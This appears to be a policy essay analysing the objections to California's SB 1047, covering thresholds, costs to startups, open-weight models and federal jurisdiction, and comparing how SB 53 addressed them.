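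The report had a full section on thresholds. A law can select companies by their characteristics, such as revenue or staff; by the cost of building a model, including compute; by the model's performance on tests; or by its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. The group wanted the choice of threshold to depend on the rule's purpose. It also asked how early developers could know they were covered, how easily the quantity could be measured, and whether outsiders could check the result.

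Compute does well on timing and ease of measurement, but the group concluded that lawmakers should not use it alone and that it worked best as an inexpensive first screen. The group thought tests of risk and measures of real-world effect were promising but not ready. It rated general measures of company size lowest, because a small company can build a dangerous model, as DeepSeek's success suggested, and a very large company may only be experimenting with AI. The group wanted a way to replace whatever measure lawmakers chose, as well as to update the threshold number.

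### The threshold that survived

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, which suggests that the choice of threshold alone did not sink the earlier bill. SB 53 also added a revenue test, although the group had warned against general measures of company size. Using both tests addresses one of the group's two worries, because a large firm that only experiments with AI will not cross the compute threshold. It doesn't address the other, that a small company could have a dangerous model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' further concern about a "regulatory cliff," where companies might stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under $500 million in revenue.

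| Complaint in the veto message | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Selects models by size and cost | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties |
| Misses dangerous smaller models | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores where people use a model | Yes | Yes |
| Cannot keep pace | Agency resets the compute number yearly | Department advises yearly; legislature decides |
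| Lacks an empirical basis | No state study | Working group's report |
| Applies stringent standards | Reasonable care, audits, limits on release | Disclosure, and keeping published promises |

The veto message was mainly about which models the state should regulate, but SB 53 mainly changed what developers had to do. The legislature openly agreed with Newsom about the problem of smaller models but put the matter off. In one of the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

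Late amendments moved SB 53 further from the position Newsom took in his veto message. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Wiener said the working group had recommended this power, according to a statement printed in a California Legislature analysis. According to the Assembly committee, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed that power, excluded all models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law Newsom signed was therefore harder for officials to update than the bill he had vetoed for not being adaptable enough. It is more open to change in one respect, because the Department of Technology may recommend an entirely new measure, such as one based on capability.

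Governor Newsom's office nevertheless called SB 53 "responsive" to the working group's recommendations. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were a little more guarded, writing that it "moves us towards" their principles.

One explanation is that Newsom's stated reason for the veto was not his real one. He helped shape the text of SB 53, so he could have pressed for a test based on deployment setting or some coverage of smaller models, but the law contains neither. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly over these points, he would presumably have insisted on at least one of them. Something else would then have decided the veto, perhaps the cost to industry or the political motives that some observers suspected.

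A more charitable explanation is that a crude threshold is tolerable when the law asks only for disclosure. If SB 1047 wrongly included a harmless model, its developer would have had to pay for yearly audits and defend its precautions in court if the state challenged them. If SB 53 makes the same mistake, the developer has to publish documents that the major companies already published voluntarily. This fits the advice to use compute as a filter for scrutiny. It also fits Newsom's wording, since he complained about "stringent standards" for basic functions, and SB 53's standards are not stringent. In his signing message, as quoted by GovTech, he praised the law for strengthening the state's ability to "monitor, evaluate and respond to" safety incidents. (He also wrote, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported, that the state would need to align the law with any federal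 standards at least as strong.)

This explanation works for harmless models that the threshold wrongly includes, but it is weak for dangerous models that the threshold misses. The "false sense of security" in the veto message came from those missed models, and SB 53 misses them too. Perhaps a disclosure law gives less false comfort because it promises less protection, but that defence is awkward for a governor who had called for severe consequences and then signed a law that caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

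The complaint about evidence holds up better. Newsom asked for a study, received one and signed a bill that cited it. The evidence of danger had also grown by then. In a press release on the California State Senate website, Wiener quoted the working group on growing evidence that models could help novices with weapons. This may well have made Newsom more willing to sign some safety law. But it can hardly explain why he accepted the same compute threshold, because the report he had commissioned made that threshold look weaker than it had in 2024.

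The second explanation is more plausible, but it implies a different objection from the one Newsom stated. If he could accept the threshold once the duties were light, his real objection to SB 1047 was how much it required of the developers of covered models. That is much closer to what the technology industry had been telling him about cost.

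## The objection that the rules would burden innovation and startups

Technology companies and investors warned that SB 1047 would slow AI development in California. They usually combined three claims: startups would have to spend money on compliance, startups would be harmed if the rules disrupted the large models they build on, and companies and investors would go elsewhere. These claims need separate answers. For example, exempting small companies from the bill would spare them the compliance spending but would not help a startup whose supplier withdraws a model.

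Some opponents gave little detail. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google expected the bill to make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that more than 130 startup founders had signed a protest letter with Y Combinator, which funds very young companies. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest case in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a 14-page letter it sent Wiener on 2 August. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the business and had a lot of money at stake.

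### What startups would have had to pay

The venture investors' trade association, NVCA, argued in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that a duty that costs every company about the same weighs most on the smallest, because a startup is typically a small team working entirely on its product. Andreessen Horowitz listed what such a team would have to take on: cybersecurity measures, a safety protocol with detailed tests, a yearly review and an outside auditor. The industry had no agreed measures of AI safety, so neither the company nor its auditor could be sure what counted as passing. Big companies have lawyers on staff for this work, while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, so Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill to help the incumbents.

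The draft at the time also required an officer to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator warned in a letter, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024) pointed out that this was wrong, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement. Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the complaint, arguing that nobody can state the size of a hypothetical catastrophe precisely, so cautious officers would list every danger their lawyers could imagine and the state would learn very little from the certificates. The final bill kept the signed statement but dropped the perjury clause.

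Wiener's main reply was that startups had nothing to comply with, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The early drafts had no such limit. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one. As training became more efficient, the second test could have brought in quite small developers. Wiener later added the $100 million floor, partly in response to founders' fears, but a draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that summer still had no dollar floor for fine-tuning. A $10 million floor for fine-tuning came in August, after Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost.

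Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training, citing several that had raised well over $100 million from investors. But startups also spend that money on salaries, failed experiments and successive models, whereas the floor applied to the computing cost of a single model. The firm also cited three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, as a sign of how quickly the bill's reach would grow. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. None of the three was made that way, so none would have counted as a covered model on that ground.

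In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused both investment firms of fabricating claims about the bill. Some of their claims were false, but the dispute over the floor also depended on what people meant by "startup". Wiener was right that a dozen people fine-tuning a model for dentists could ignore its requirements, but if the word also includes a two-year-old lab with several hundred million dollars of venture capital and almost no sales, the bill could fully cover some startups.

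The two sides also disagreed about liability. Wiener argued that anyone injured by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, whatever the developer's size. Andreessen Horowitz replied that software contracts usually prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses, and that the bill added penalties and court orders that existing law did not provide. Both points are correct, but the added penalties applied only to developers of covered models, so they don't show that ordinary startups faced a new risk.

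### Startups as customers of the large developers

Most AI startups build products on a large model that they rent access to or download, so SB 1047 would have affected them through their suppliers. Fortune (2024) quoted an earlier open letter from Andreessen Horowitz that predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. The August letter described one way this could happen, in which the attorney general wins an order shutting down a model and every company that relies on it suddenly loses its product.

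The $100 million floor does not protect startups from losing a supplier's model in a shutdown, because those startups are already outside the bill. The final text required developers to consider whether a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not mention their other customers. Still, the attorney general would have needed a court's agreement to force a shutdown, and a judge who found a model dangerous enough to shut down would have weighed startups' losses against a possible mass-casualty event. Startups were more likely to face delays, if a supplier held back a model while it finished testing or argued with its auditor. A supplier might also have stopped releasing its weights, which is the main concern in the separate objection about open models.

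SB 1047 offered startups some compensation through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The bill's findings listed startups and academic researchers among those who should have access to computing power. But the legislature had not appropriated money for the cluster, so founders had little reason to weigh it against the burden of complying now. An earlier provision would have helped them more immediately. The spring draft required developers of covered models to publish uniform prices for commercial access and forbade unlawful discrimination between customers, but the final bill dropped that duty.

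SB 53 greatly reduces the danger to customers because it does not let the state order a shutdown. *More on SB 53* raised a smaller problem, that a developer might have to publish a new report or pay a fine when an unrelated company modifies its model. It proposed a one-sentence fix, and business groups asked for a similar clarification in September 2025. The enacted text does not include this clarification, but it places the reporting duty on a frontier developer "deploying" a model, which most naturally means the developer releasing that version.

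### Whether companies would leave California

OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). A coalition letter reproduced in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) argued that losing even a few successful startups could damage California's finances, because the state had a budget deficit and relied heavily on taxing capital gains.

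To support the prediction, Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had moved their headquarters to Texas, that Apple had announced plans for a $1 billion campus in North Carolina, and that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Technology companies do sometimes leave California or plan to expand elsewhere, but all of these examples predate SB 1047, and companies also move for cheaper land, lower taxes or their founders' politics.

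Wiener replied that moving to Austin would not help a lab that still did business in California. He noted that people had also predicted an exodus over the state's privacy law, and that San Francisco had recovered after many in the industry declared it finished.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed the legal premise, arguing that a developer outside California might claim to be exempt because courts presume that a state law stops at the state's borders and the draft never mentioned doing business in California. The firm had a point about the drafting, since the final bill defined a developer by what it trained and didn't mention location. A court might have had to decide how far the duties reached. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer in the same way, so any resulting incentive to leave California remains in the law Newsom signed.

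The firm's other examples came from Europe, where Meta and Apple had announced that they would hold back some AI products because of EU regulation. These examples are good evidence that a company will sometimes withhold a product from a market with demanding rules. But both companies were based in California and were withholding products from customers abroad. This supports Wiener's view that where a company sells is what matters, and suggests that Californians would have been more likely to lose access to a model than the company that made it.

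### Wiener's argument that a disaster would cost more

Wiener also argued that safety rules protect innovation. In his July 2024 letter, he warned that a serious accident could destroy public trust and, with it, the industry's freedom to experiment. In September 2025, Assembly member Diane Dixon, a Republican who had voted against SB 1047, asked him how legislators could know that SB 53 would not stifle innovation. The San Francisco Public Press reported his reply that if "something goes badly awry", the public reaction could stifle innovation far more. Dixon voted for the bill the next day, though she may have had other reasons.

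Wiener's argument depends on the rules making a disaster less likely. Andreessen Horowitz thought they would not, because building biological weapons and attacking computer networks are already crimes. But criminal law punishes the attacker and gives a developer little reason to check whether its model would help one. To fill that gap, SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models and take reasonable care. SB 53 relies mostly on developers' own promises, so Wiener's argument supports it less than it supports SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

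### Three developers under the two bills

Three hypothetical companies show where the burdens would have fallen. The first is a startup that spends $3 million fine-tuning another company's model. The second is a young lab with $80 million in annual revenue that spends $150 million on computing to train its own model. The third is an established company with $10 billion in revenue and a $1 billion training run. The lab and the established company each use more than 10^26 operations in training.

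| Developer | Duties under SB 1047 | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup, $3 million of fine-tuning | None | None |
| Young lab, $80 million in revenue | Secure the model and be able to shut it down; write and follow a safety protocol; test and take reasonable care before release; hire a yearly auditor; send the state signed statements; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers and run an anonymous channel for them | Publish a short transparency report; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers in safety roles |
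| Established company, $10 billion in revenue | The same as the young lab | The young lab's duties, plus a published framework that it must follow, risk summaries at release and for internal use, and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers |

A startup that spends $3 million fine-tuning someone else's large model would be well outside SB 1047. Wiener's office put the price of 10^26 operations at more than $100 million. At that price, $3 million buys at most 3 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the fine-tuning threshold, so the startup would have been exempt even under the summer draft that had no dollar floor for fine-tuning. SB 53 would not cover the startup either, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations, and building on someone else's large model does not count.

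The complaint about direct cost was strongest for the young lab. SB 1047 gave it the same duties as a company with 125 times its revenue, and penalties could have taken a larger share of its revenue. At the 10% cap for a first violation, the lab could have owed $15 million, nearly a fifth of its annual revenue, while the established company could have owed $100 million, or 1% of its revenue. SB 53 requires little more from the young lab than a web page and an incident report, and sets no fine if it fails to provide them. The lab's revenue could grow sixfold before it reached the threshold for the full duties, which would begin the following year.

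SB 53 covers some developers that SB 1047 would have exempted. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, cites expert estimates that a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A lab that crossed the threshold for $80 million would have been exempt from SB 1047 because it had spent less than $100 million, but it must publish a transparency report under SB 53. By this measure, SB 53 has the wider scope even though industry found it easier to accept, but it requires little of the additional companies.

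### Estimates of the cost, and the first year of SB 53

The debate over SB 1047 produced many predictions of heavy costs but few figures. The official analyses covered costs to the state, not to companies. For SB 53, the California Legislature estimated the costs of items such as the consortium and the Labor Commissioner's enforcement work, some of which it could describe only as "unknown but potentially significant".

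The closest published estimates of what companies would spend on compliance are for other rules. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, examined AB 1018, a bill on automated systems that make important decisions about people. He asked four large language models to estimate the cost of complying and got $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, a related article from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used the same kind of method on California privacy rules and a federal regulation. It had three chatbots play compliance officers and estimate the hours of work involved. The article also called conventional compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable", but the chatbots' estimates are hardly firmer evidence, since nobody has measured how long the work takes.

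For a sense of scale, suppose SB 1047 had cost the young lab ten times Rinehart's highest estimate, or $60 million over ten years. That is $6 million a year, or 4% of what the lab spent on one training run. It would be a real expense for a company with $80 million in revenue, but it would not obviously stop the lab from training models. The larger worry was probably uncertainty. Unlike an auditor's fee, the risk that a court will find a lab's precautions unreasonable after an accident is hard to budget for.

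SB 53 should add little cost for the largest developers, since they already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic told legislators that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. A common rule can therefore stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. Even so, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called quarterly reporting unnecessary in a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a mistake before facing a fine of up to $1 million.

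SB 53's full duties apply to few companies. In autumn 2025 the San Francisco Public Press named five that met the thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The list was partly inference, because developers rarely publish how much computing they use. *SB 53 FAQs* found that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations. More companies have probably passed that level since, because training runs have kept growing.

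SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it is a poor test of the predicted exodus. A company could leave for many other reasons, so its departure would be weak evidence unless its managers or internal documents tied the move to the law. If every company stayed, that would show only that developers can tolerate a disclosure law, whereas the warnings of 2024 were about audits, legal liability and limits on release. AEI, a likely critic of regulation, gave a favourable early verdict in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

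### How much this objection explains

Newsom cited innovation and was evidently concerned about the AI industry's health. Before the veto, he said that the bill might have a "chilling effect" on AI development and that he wanted regulation that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". In the veto message, he mentioned California's share of the world's leading AI companies near the top, warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and ended by asking for protection that did not unnecessarily thwart the technology's promise. But he said nothing about startups or compliance costs, and he complained that the bill left out smaller models, an exemption that a governor worried about small developers would be expected to support.

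Lawmakers amended both bills to protect smaller companies. SB 1047 already had both of its spending thresholds when Newsom vetoed it, so the direct burden on ordinary startups that Y Combinator's founders feared cannot explain the veto. Andreessen Horowitz, which had asked for relief, still opposed the bill in August 2024, after Wiener had added the $100 million threshold.

SB 53 went further, listing "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its findings. In September 2025, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. This helps companies like the young lab in the example, which SB 1047 had treated the same as Google. The change shows that legislators took the objection seriously and that Newsom was comfortable with a law that spared young companies, but not that he would have vetoed the bill without it. All five companies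 that the San Francisco Public Press named were above the higher threshold, so the change made no difference to the best-known developers.

In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to the revenue threshold because small developers could also build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". This was a reasonable position, and the working group had made much the same point. But sparing startups was not the main priority of the Chamber and its allies, who also represent large companies that would have the full duties while smaller rivals did not.

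The broader complaint, that SB 1047 put too heavy a burden on the companies it covered, fits the two outcomes much better, because SB 53 lightened the duties of every developer, including the richest. Startups were the objection's most sympathetic example, but it was the burden on frontier developers that mattered to the outcome.

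## The objection that the bill would harm open-weight AI

Developers that publish their models' weights had an objection to SB 1047 that other frontier developers did not share. Critics argued that the bill made developers responsible for what other people did with a model after its release, and that the only safe response would be to keep the weights private. A company that sells access to a model runs it on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up those powers if it publishes the weights.

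### How a safety duty could discourage open releases

The journalist Timothy B. Lee used Meta to illustrate the problem in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (Understanding AI, July 2024). Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them until the refusals disappear, and Meta probably cannot prevent it. SB 1047's duties also covered a model's "derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. If someone removed a future Llama's safeguards and used it to do $500 million of damage to a power grid, the attorney general could sue Meta for failing to guard against the misuse.

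The largest Llama model then available was trained with less than half the compute that would have brought it under the bill, so the worry was about the next generation of models.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which otherwise defended the bill, had a similar doubt. It wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across the range of fine-tuning for which the bill held it responsible. The June 2024 draft left the original developer responsible for modified versions until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, nearly a third of the compute that brought a model under the bill. Yet OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4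 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

Lee also doubted that a court would let a developer weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. A model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software also helps defenders fix them, and the defenders might gain more. He expected cautious lawyers to advise Meta against releasing any model above the threshold if the law was unclear on this point. The market could then split into powerful proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

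Some supporters of the bill agreed with critics that it might stop an open release, but thought that it should. Mowshowitz told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped a developer, that was a sign the developer ought to have been stopped. This position is reasonable if training on a few hundred examples can turn the model into a competent weapons adviser, because nobody can recall the model after its release, but much less so if the model is only as useful to criminals as a truck.

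### Who made the objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that making developers liable for other people's misuse would stop companies from distributing open models, and that academic research and startups would suffer. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM founded to promote open AI, also opposed the bill. After the veto, Meta told The Verge that SB 1047 would have "broken the state's long tradition of fostering open-source development".

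Meta had an obvious commercial interest, but the objection also came from outside the large developers. An online *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. It added that outside researchers rely on open models to study how AI systems work internally and how to make them safer. This was awkward for the bill's supporters because it meant a safety law could slow safety research.

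Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on 8 August with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. They argued that developers of open models cannot promise that nobody will misuse them, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is weak because a kidnapper can easily write a note without a word processor, whereas SB 1047 was about models that gave substantial help with mass-casualty attacks. The three organisations also asked, more practically, that the law assign each duty to whoever was technically able to carry it out.

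In an August 2024 article for Fortune, Fei-Fei Li focused on the shutdown requirement, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might later switch it off. Members of Congress cited her article and repeated the argument. Lovely called her claim about the "kill switch" false in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. By the time Li wrote, the bill's author and the Assembly had already done much to address her objection.

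### The two amendments

The bill as it stood in early June 2024 was meant to exempt some released models from the shutdown requirement, but the exemption depended on the terms of the licence, and the Chamber of Commerce complained that it was hard to interpret. The Assembly committee replaced the exemption with a simpler rule that developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled. The committee said open-source developers could "rest easy", since the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

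The June wording still listed "a covered model" without specifying who had to control it, so Li's worry had some basis. The final text from the California Legislature limited the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirmed that once a developer had released the weights, it did not have to be able to shut down other people's copies. The bill's separate rules for very large computing clusters could still have affected a customer running an open model, but a startup with a copy on its own machines would not have faced a shutdown.

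The second amendment dealt with responsibility for modified models. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill in April counted a model as hazardous even if the danger appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. A later draft stopped treating a model as a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. The Assembly committee changed this to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August Wiener added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. People who fine-tuned a model would become the developers of a new covered model, and take on the duties for it, only if they passed both thresholds.

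Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, presented the $10 million threshold as a protection for open source. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he stressed that no agency could change it and explained that people would have to count only their own fine-tuning toward it. This matters for open models because someone who downloads one often cannot tell how much fine-tuning others have already done.

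The $10 million threshold would have made little difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, as Lee estimated, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so anyone who crossed the compute threshold would already have spent about three times the new minimum. The dollar threshold would have mattered only after computing became much cheaper or the state lowered the compute threshold. It also would have protected the people who modified models but not the companies that released them. A university that spent $1 million on fine-tuning would have had no obligations under the bill, but Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what such modifications might do.

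The final definition of a derivative may have left Meta a loophole. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the cheap modifications that worried Meta most. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a careful lawyer would not have relied on it, because elsewhere the bill required developers to test for the effects of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

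### What worry remained, and Lessig's reply

The August amendments softened the bill by requiring "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance" and by making clear that a developer was not responsible if its model had not materially helped the attacker. But the bill still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, including through its derivatives. An open developer therefore had to judge, before an irreversible release, what strangers might do with the weights for years afterwards.

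The amendments did not persuade several objectors. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but found "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design. Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed. In LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*, it warned that SB 1047 would leave AI less safe and more concentrated in a few large companies. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the bill made anyone who created anything responsible for the whole chain of innovation that followed. That overstates the final text, but Mozilla's continued opposition suggests that it objected mainly to the developer's responsibility for later versions, which the amendments had narrowed but not removed.

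The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig thought the objection was wrong. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) pointed out that a developer would not be liable for a stranger's misuse unless the state showed that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Like Wiener, he thought negligence law already required such care, and he added that disclaimers in open-source licences do not override that duty. In his view, people who give away software have no special right to create unreasonable risks of mass casualties.

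He then argued that the bill would make open models more attractive. He compared the shutdown capability to a circuit breaker in an electrical grid, which nobody thinks discourages companies from making appliances. In his view, a business that builds on a dangerous model can be sued, so it should prefer a model that someone can shut down. By making open models safer, the bill would therefore lead more businesses to use them.

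Lessig's circuit-breaker argument conflicts with his assurance that the shutdown duty did not cover copies run by other people. If so, a startup running its own copy of an open model would get no circuit breaker from the developer. The argument works better for the bill's testing duties. A startup that downloads a model rarely wants to remove its safeguards, so it would benefit if the developer had tested them properly. But those safeguards would do little against an attacker who deliberately removes them, and such attacks were what made releasing the weights legally risky.

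Lessig was right that the final bill did not ban open models or make their developers automatically liable. But Lee's narrower prediction, that the bill would make companies reluctant to release the largest open models, still applied after the amendments.

### What Newsom said, and what he left out

On 17 September, 12 days before the veto, Newsom himself told a Salesforce conference in San Francisco that he was worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", as the law firm Covington & Burling recorded. According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024), he was also weighing which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical. But the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quoted him as feeling "a deep sense of responsibility"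 to address the more extreme concerns.

In his veto message, Newsom repeated his distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, as a complaint about evidence, but he did not mention open source, which he had just brought up on stage. He may have decided that the amendments had dealt with most of that concern, or his staff may have folded it into the message's general language about innovation. He may also have been repeating what people in the industry had told him, without ever giving it much weight.

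Newsom's September remark shows that he had heard the objection, so concern about open source plausibly contributed to the veto even though his veto message doesn't mention it. If it had been his main reason, he would probably have included it in the message. His choice of Li to help design the next policy doesn't settle how much the objection mattered, since he could have valued her expertise without accepting her argument about the kill switch.

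Opponents of the bill saw the veto as a clear victory. Andrew Ng, who had called SB 1047 an attack on open source, wrote "We won!" at the start of *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*.

### Open weights under SB 53

SB 53 applies to open-weight developers but imposes few requirements on them that other developers do not also face. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A company that publishes the weights of a new frontier model must therefore publish a transparency report, just as it would if it sold access. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it secures its unreleased model weights.

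SB 53 omits the duties that open developers had feared. It has no shutdown requirement, no standard of care for modified versions and no ban on releasing dangerous weights, beyond whatever a large developer promises in its own framework. Incident reporting fits open models less well, because a company that cannot see how people use its model may never discover an incident.

By September 2025 the objection had also lost its most prominent advocates. In its summary of the opposition to SB 53, the committee listed five organisations, all business or technology trade groups, but cautioned that some positions might be out of date. Neither Mozilla nor Hugging Face was on the list. Meanwhile, the release of strong Chinese open-weight models had made it harder to argue that a California law could determine whether such models existed.

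Newsom signed SB 53, which dropped the duties that open-weight developers objected to most, as one would expect if their objection had mattered to him. But SB 53 also dropped those duties for companies that keep their weights private, so his veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53 don't show whether he was responding to concerns about open models or to the wider complaint about the burden on frontier developers.

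Large developers' decisions about open releases in 2025 did not follow the pattern that the debate over SB 1047 suggested. In July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, citing safety and not mentioning California. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Both companies acted before SB 53 became law, so their choices don't show its effects. But OpenAI's test is relevant to SB 1047 because it shows that a developer can test at least some of the changes others might make to its model before releasing the weights.

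## The objection that frontier AI is a federal matter

Some opponents of SB 1047 thought that no state should write safety rules for frontier models, whatever the rules said. Eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, partly for this reason, and OpenAI told Wiener that such rules had to come from the federal government. Wiener could not meet this objection with amendments, such as exempting startups or narrowing the shutdown requirement, because the bill would still be a state law.

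### The case for leaving the rules to Washington

The argument is strongest for weapons. To judge whether a model gives serious help with a pathogen or a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps attackers usually fail at, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener in a letter of 21 August 2024 that this work belonged with bodies such as the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new federal office that was writing guidance on AI risks. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general and a new state board a large role in that work. OpenAI warned that states competing with federal agencies for scarce specialists would spread expertise too thinly.

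OpenAI also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". If one state required a developer to publish certain test results and another required it to keep them secret, the developer could not obey both. More often, it would have to follow the strictest state's rule on each point, which would leave it subject to a combination of rules that no legislature had chosen.

Another objection concerns democratic accountability. If a company changes how it trains a model to comply with California law, the product it sells in Ohio changes too. Ohioans cannot vote out California's legislators, but voters in both states elect members of Congress.

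Two of the members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, added that a state's power stops too soon. As the House Science Committee Democrats published their argument, a developer could release an open model in another state and Californians could download it anyway. Only the federal government can negotiate with other countries, and they thought it should control the physical materials and tools that an attacker would need to build a weapon. OpenAI made a related point about open models, that decisions on releasing them involve export controls and investment rules, which are federal. (Both letters also cited competition with China.)

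### The letters from Congress

The eight members, all Democrats, wrote to Newsom on 15 August 2024, before the bill reached the Assembly floor. They were Lofgren, Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and J. Luis Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it a rare move, since members of Congress usually leave state bills to the state. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that they described the dangers that motivated the bill as "hypothetical". Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also told Newsom that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", according to Roll Call (2024).

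Lofgren and Eshoo made the jurisdictional argument most fully four days later, in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special exemptions under the federal Clean Air Act when others in Congress wanted to override them. But they thought the federal interest in frontier AI was substantial enough that the state should defer.

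This distinction is less clear than they made it sound. Air pollution also crosses borders, and manufacturers also find it expensive to make a separate product for California. National security is the better reason for treating AI differently, but it applies to only some of the bill. For example, it has little to do with whether a company may punish an employee for reporting a danger.

Lofgren and Eshoo seem to have recognised this. They told Rivas that they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its planned public computing cluster, and they welcomed the public reporting requirements that Wiener had just added. A state law with those three parts would look a lot like SB 53. So even two of the leading advocates of federal control objected less to a state law on frontier AI than to the duties and liability in SB 1047.

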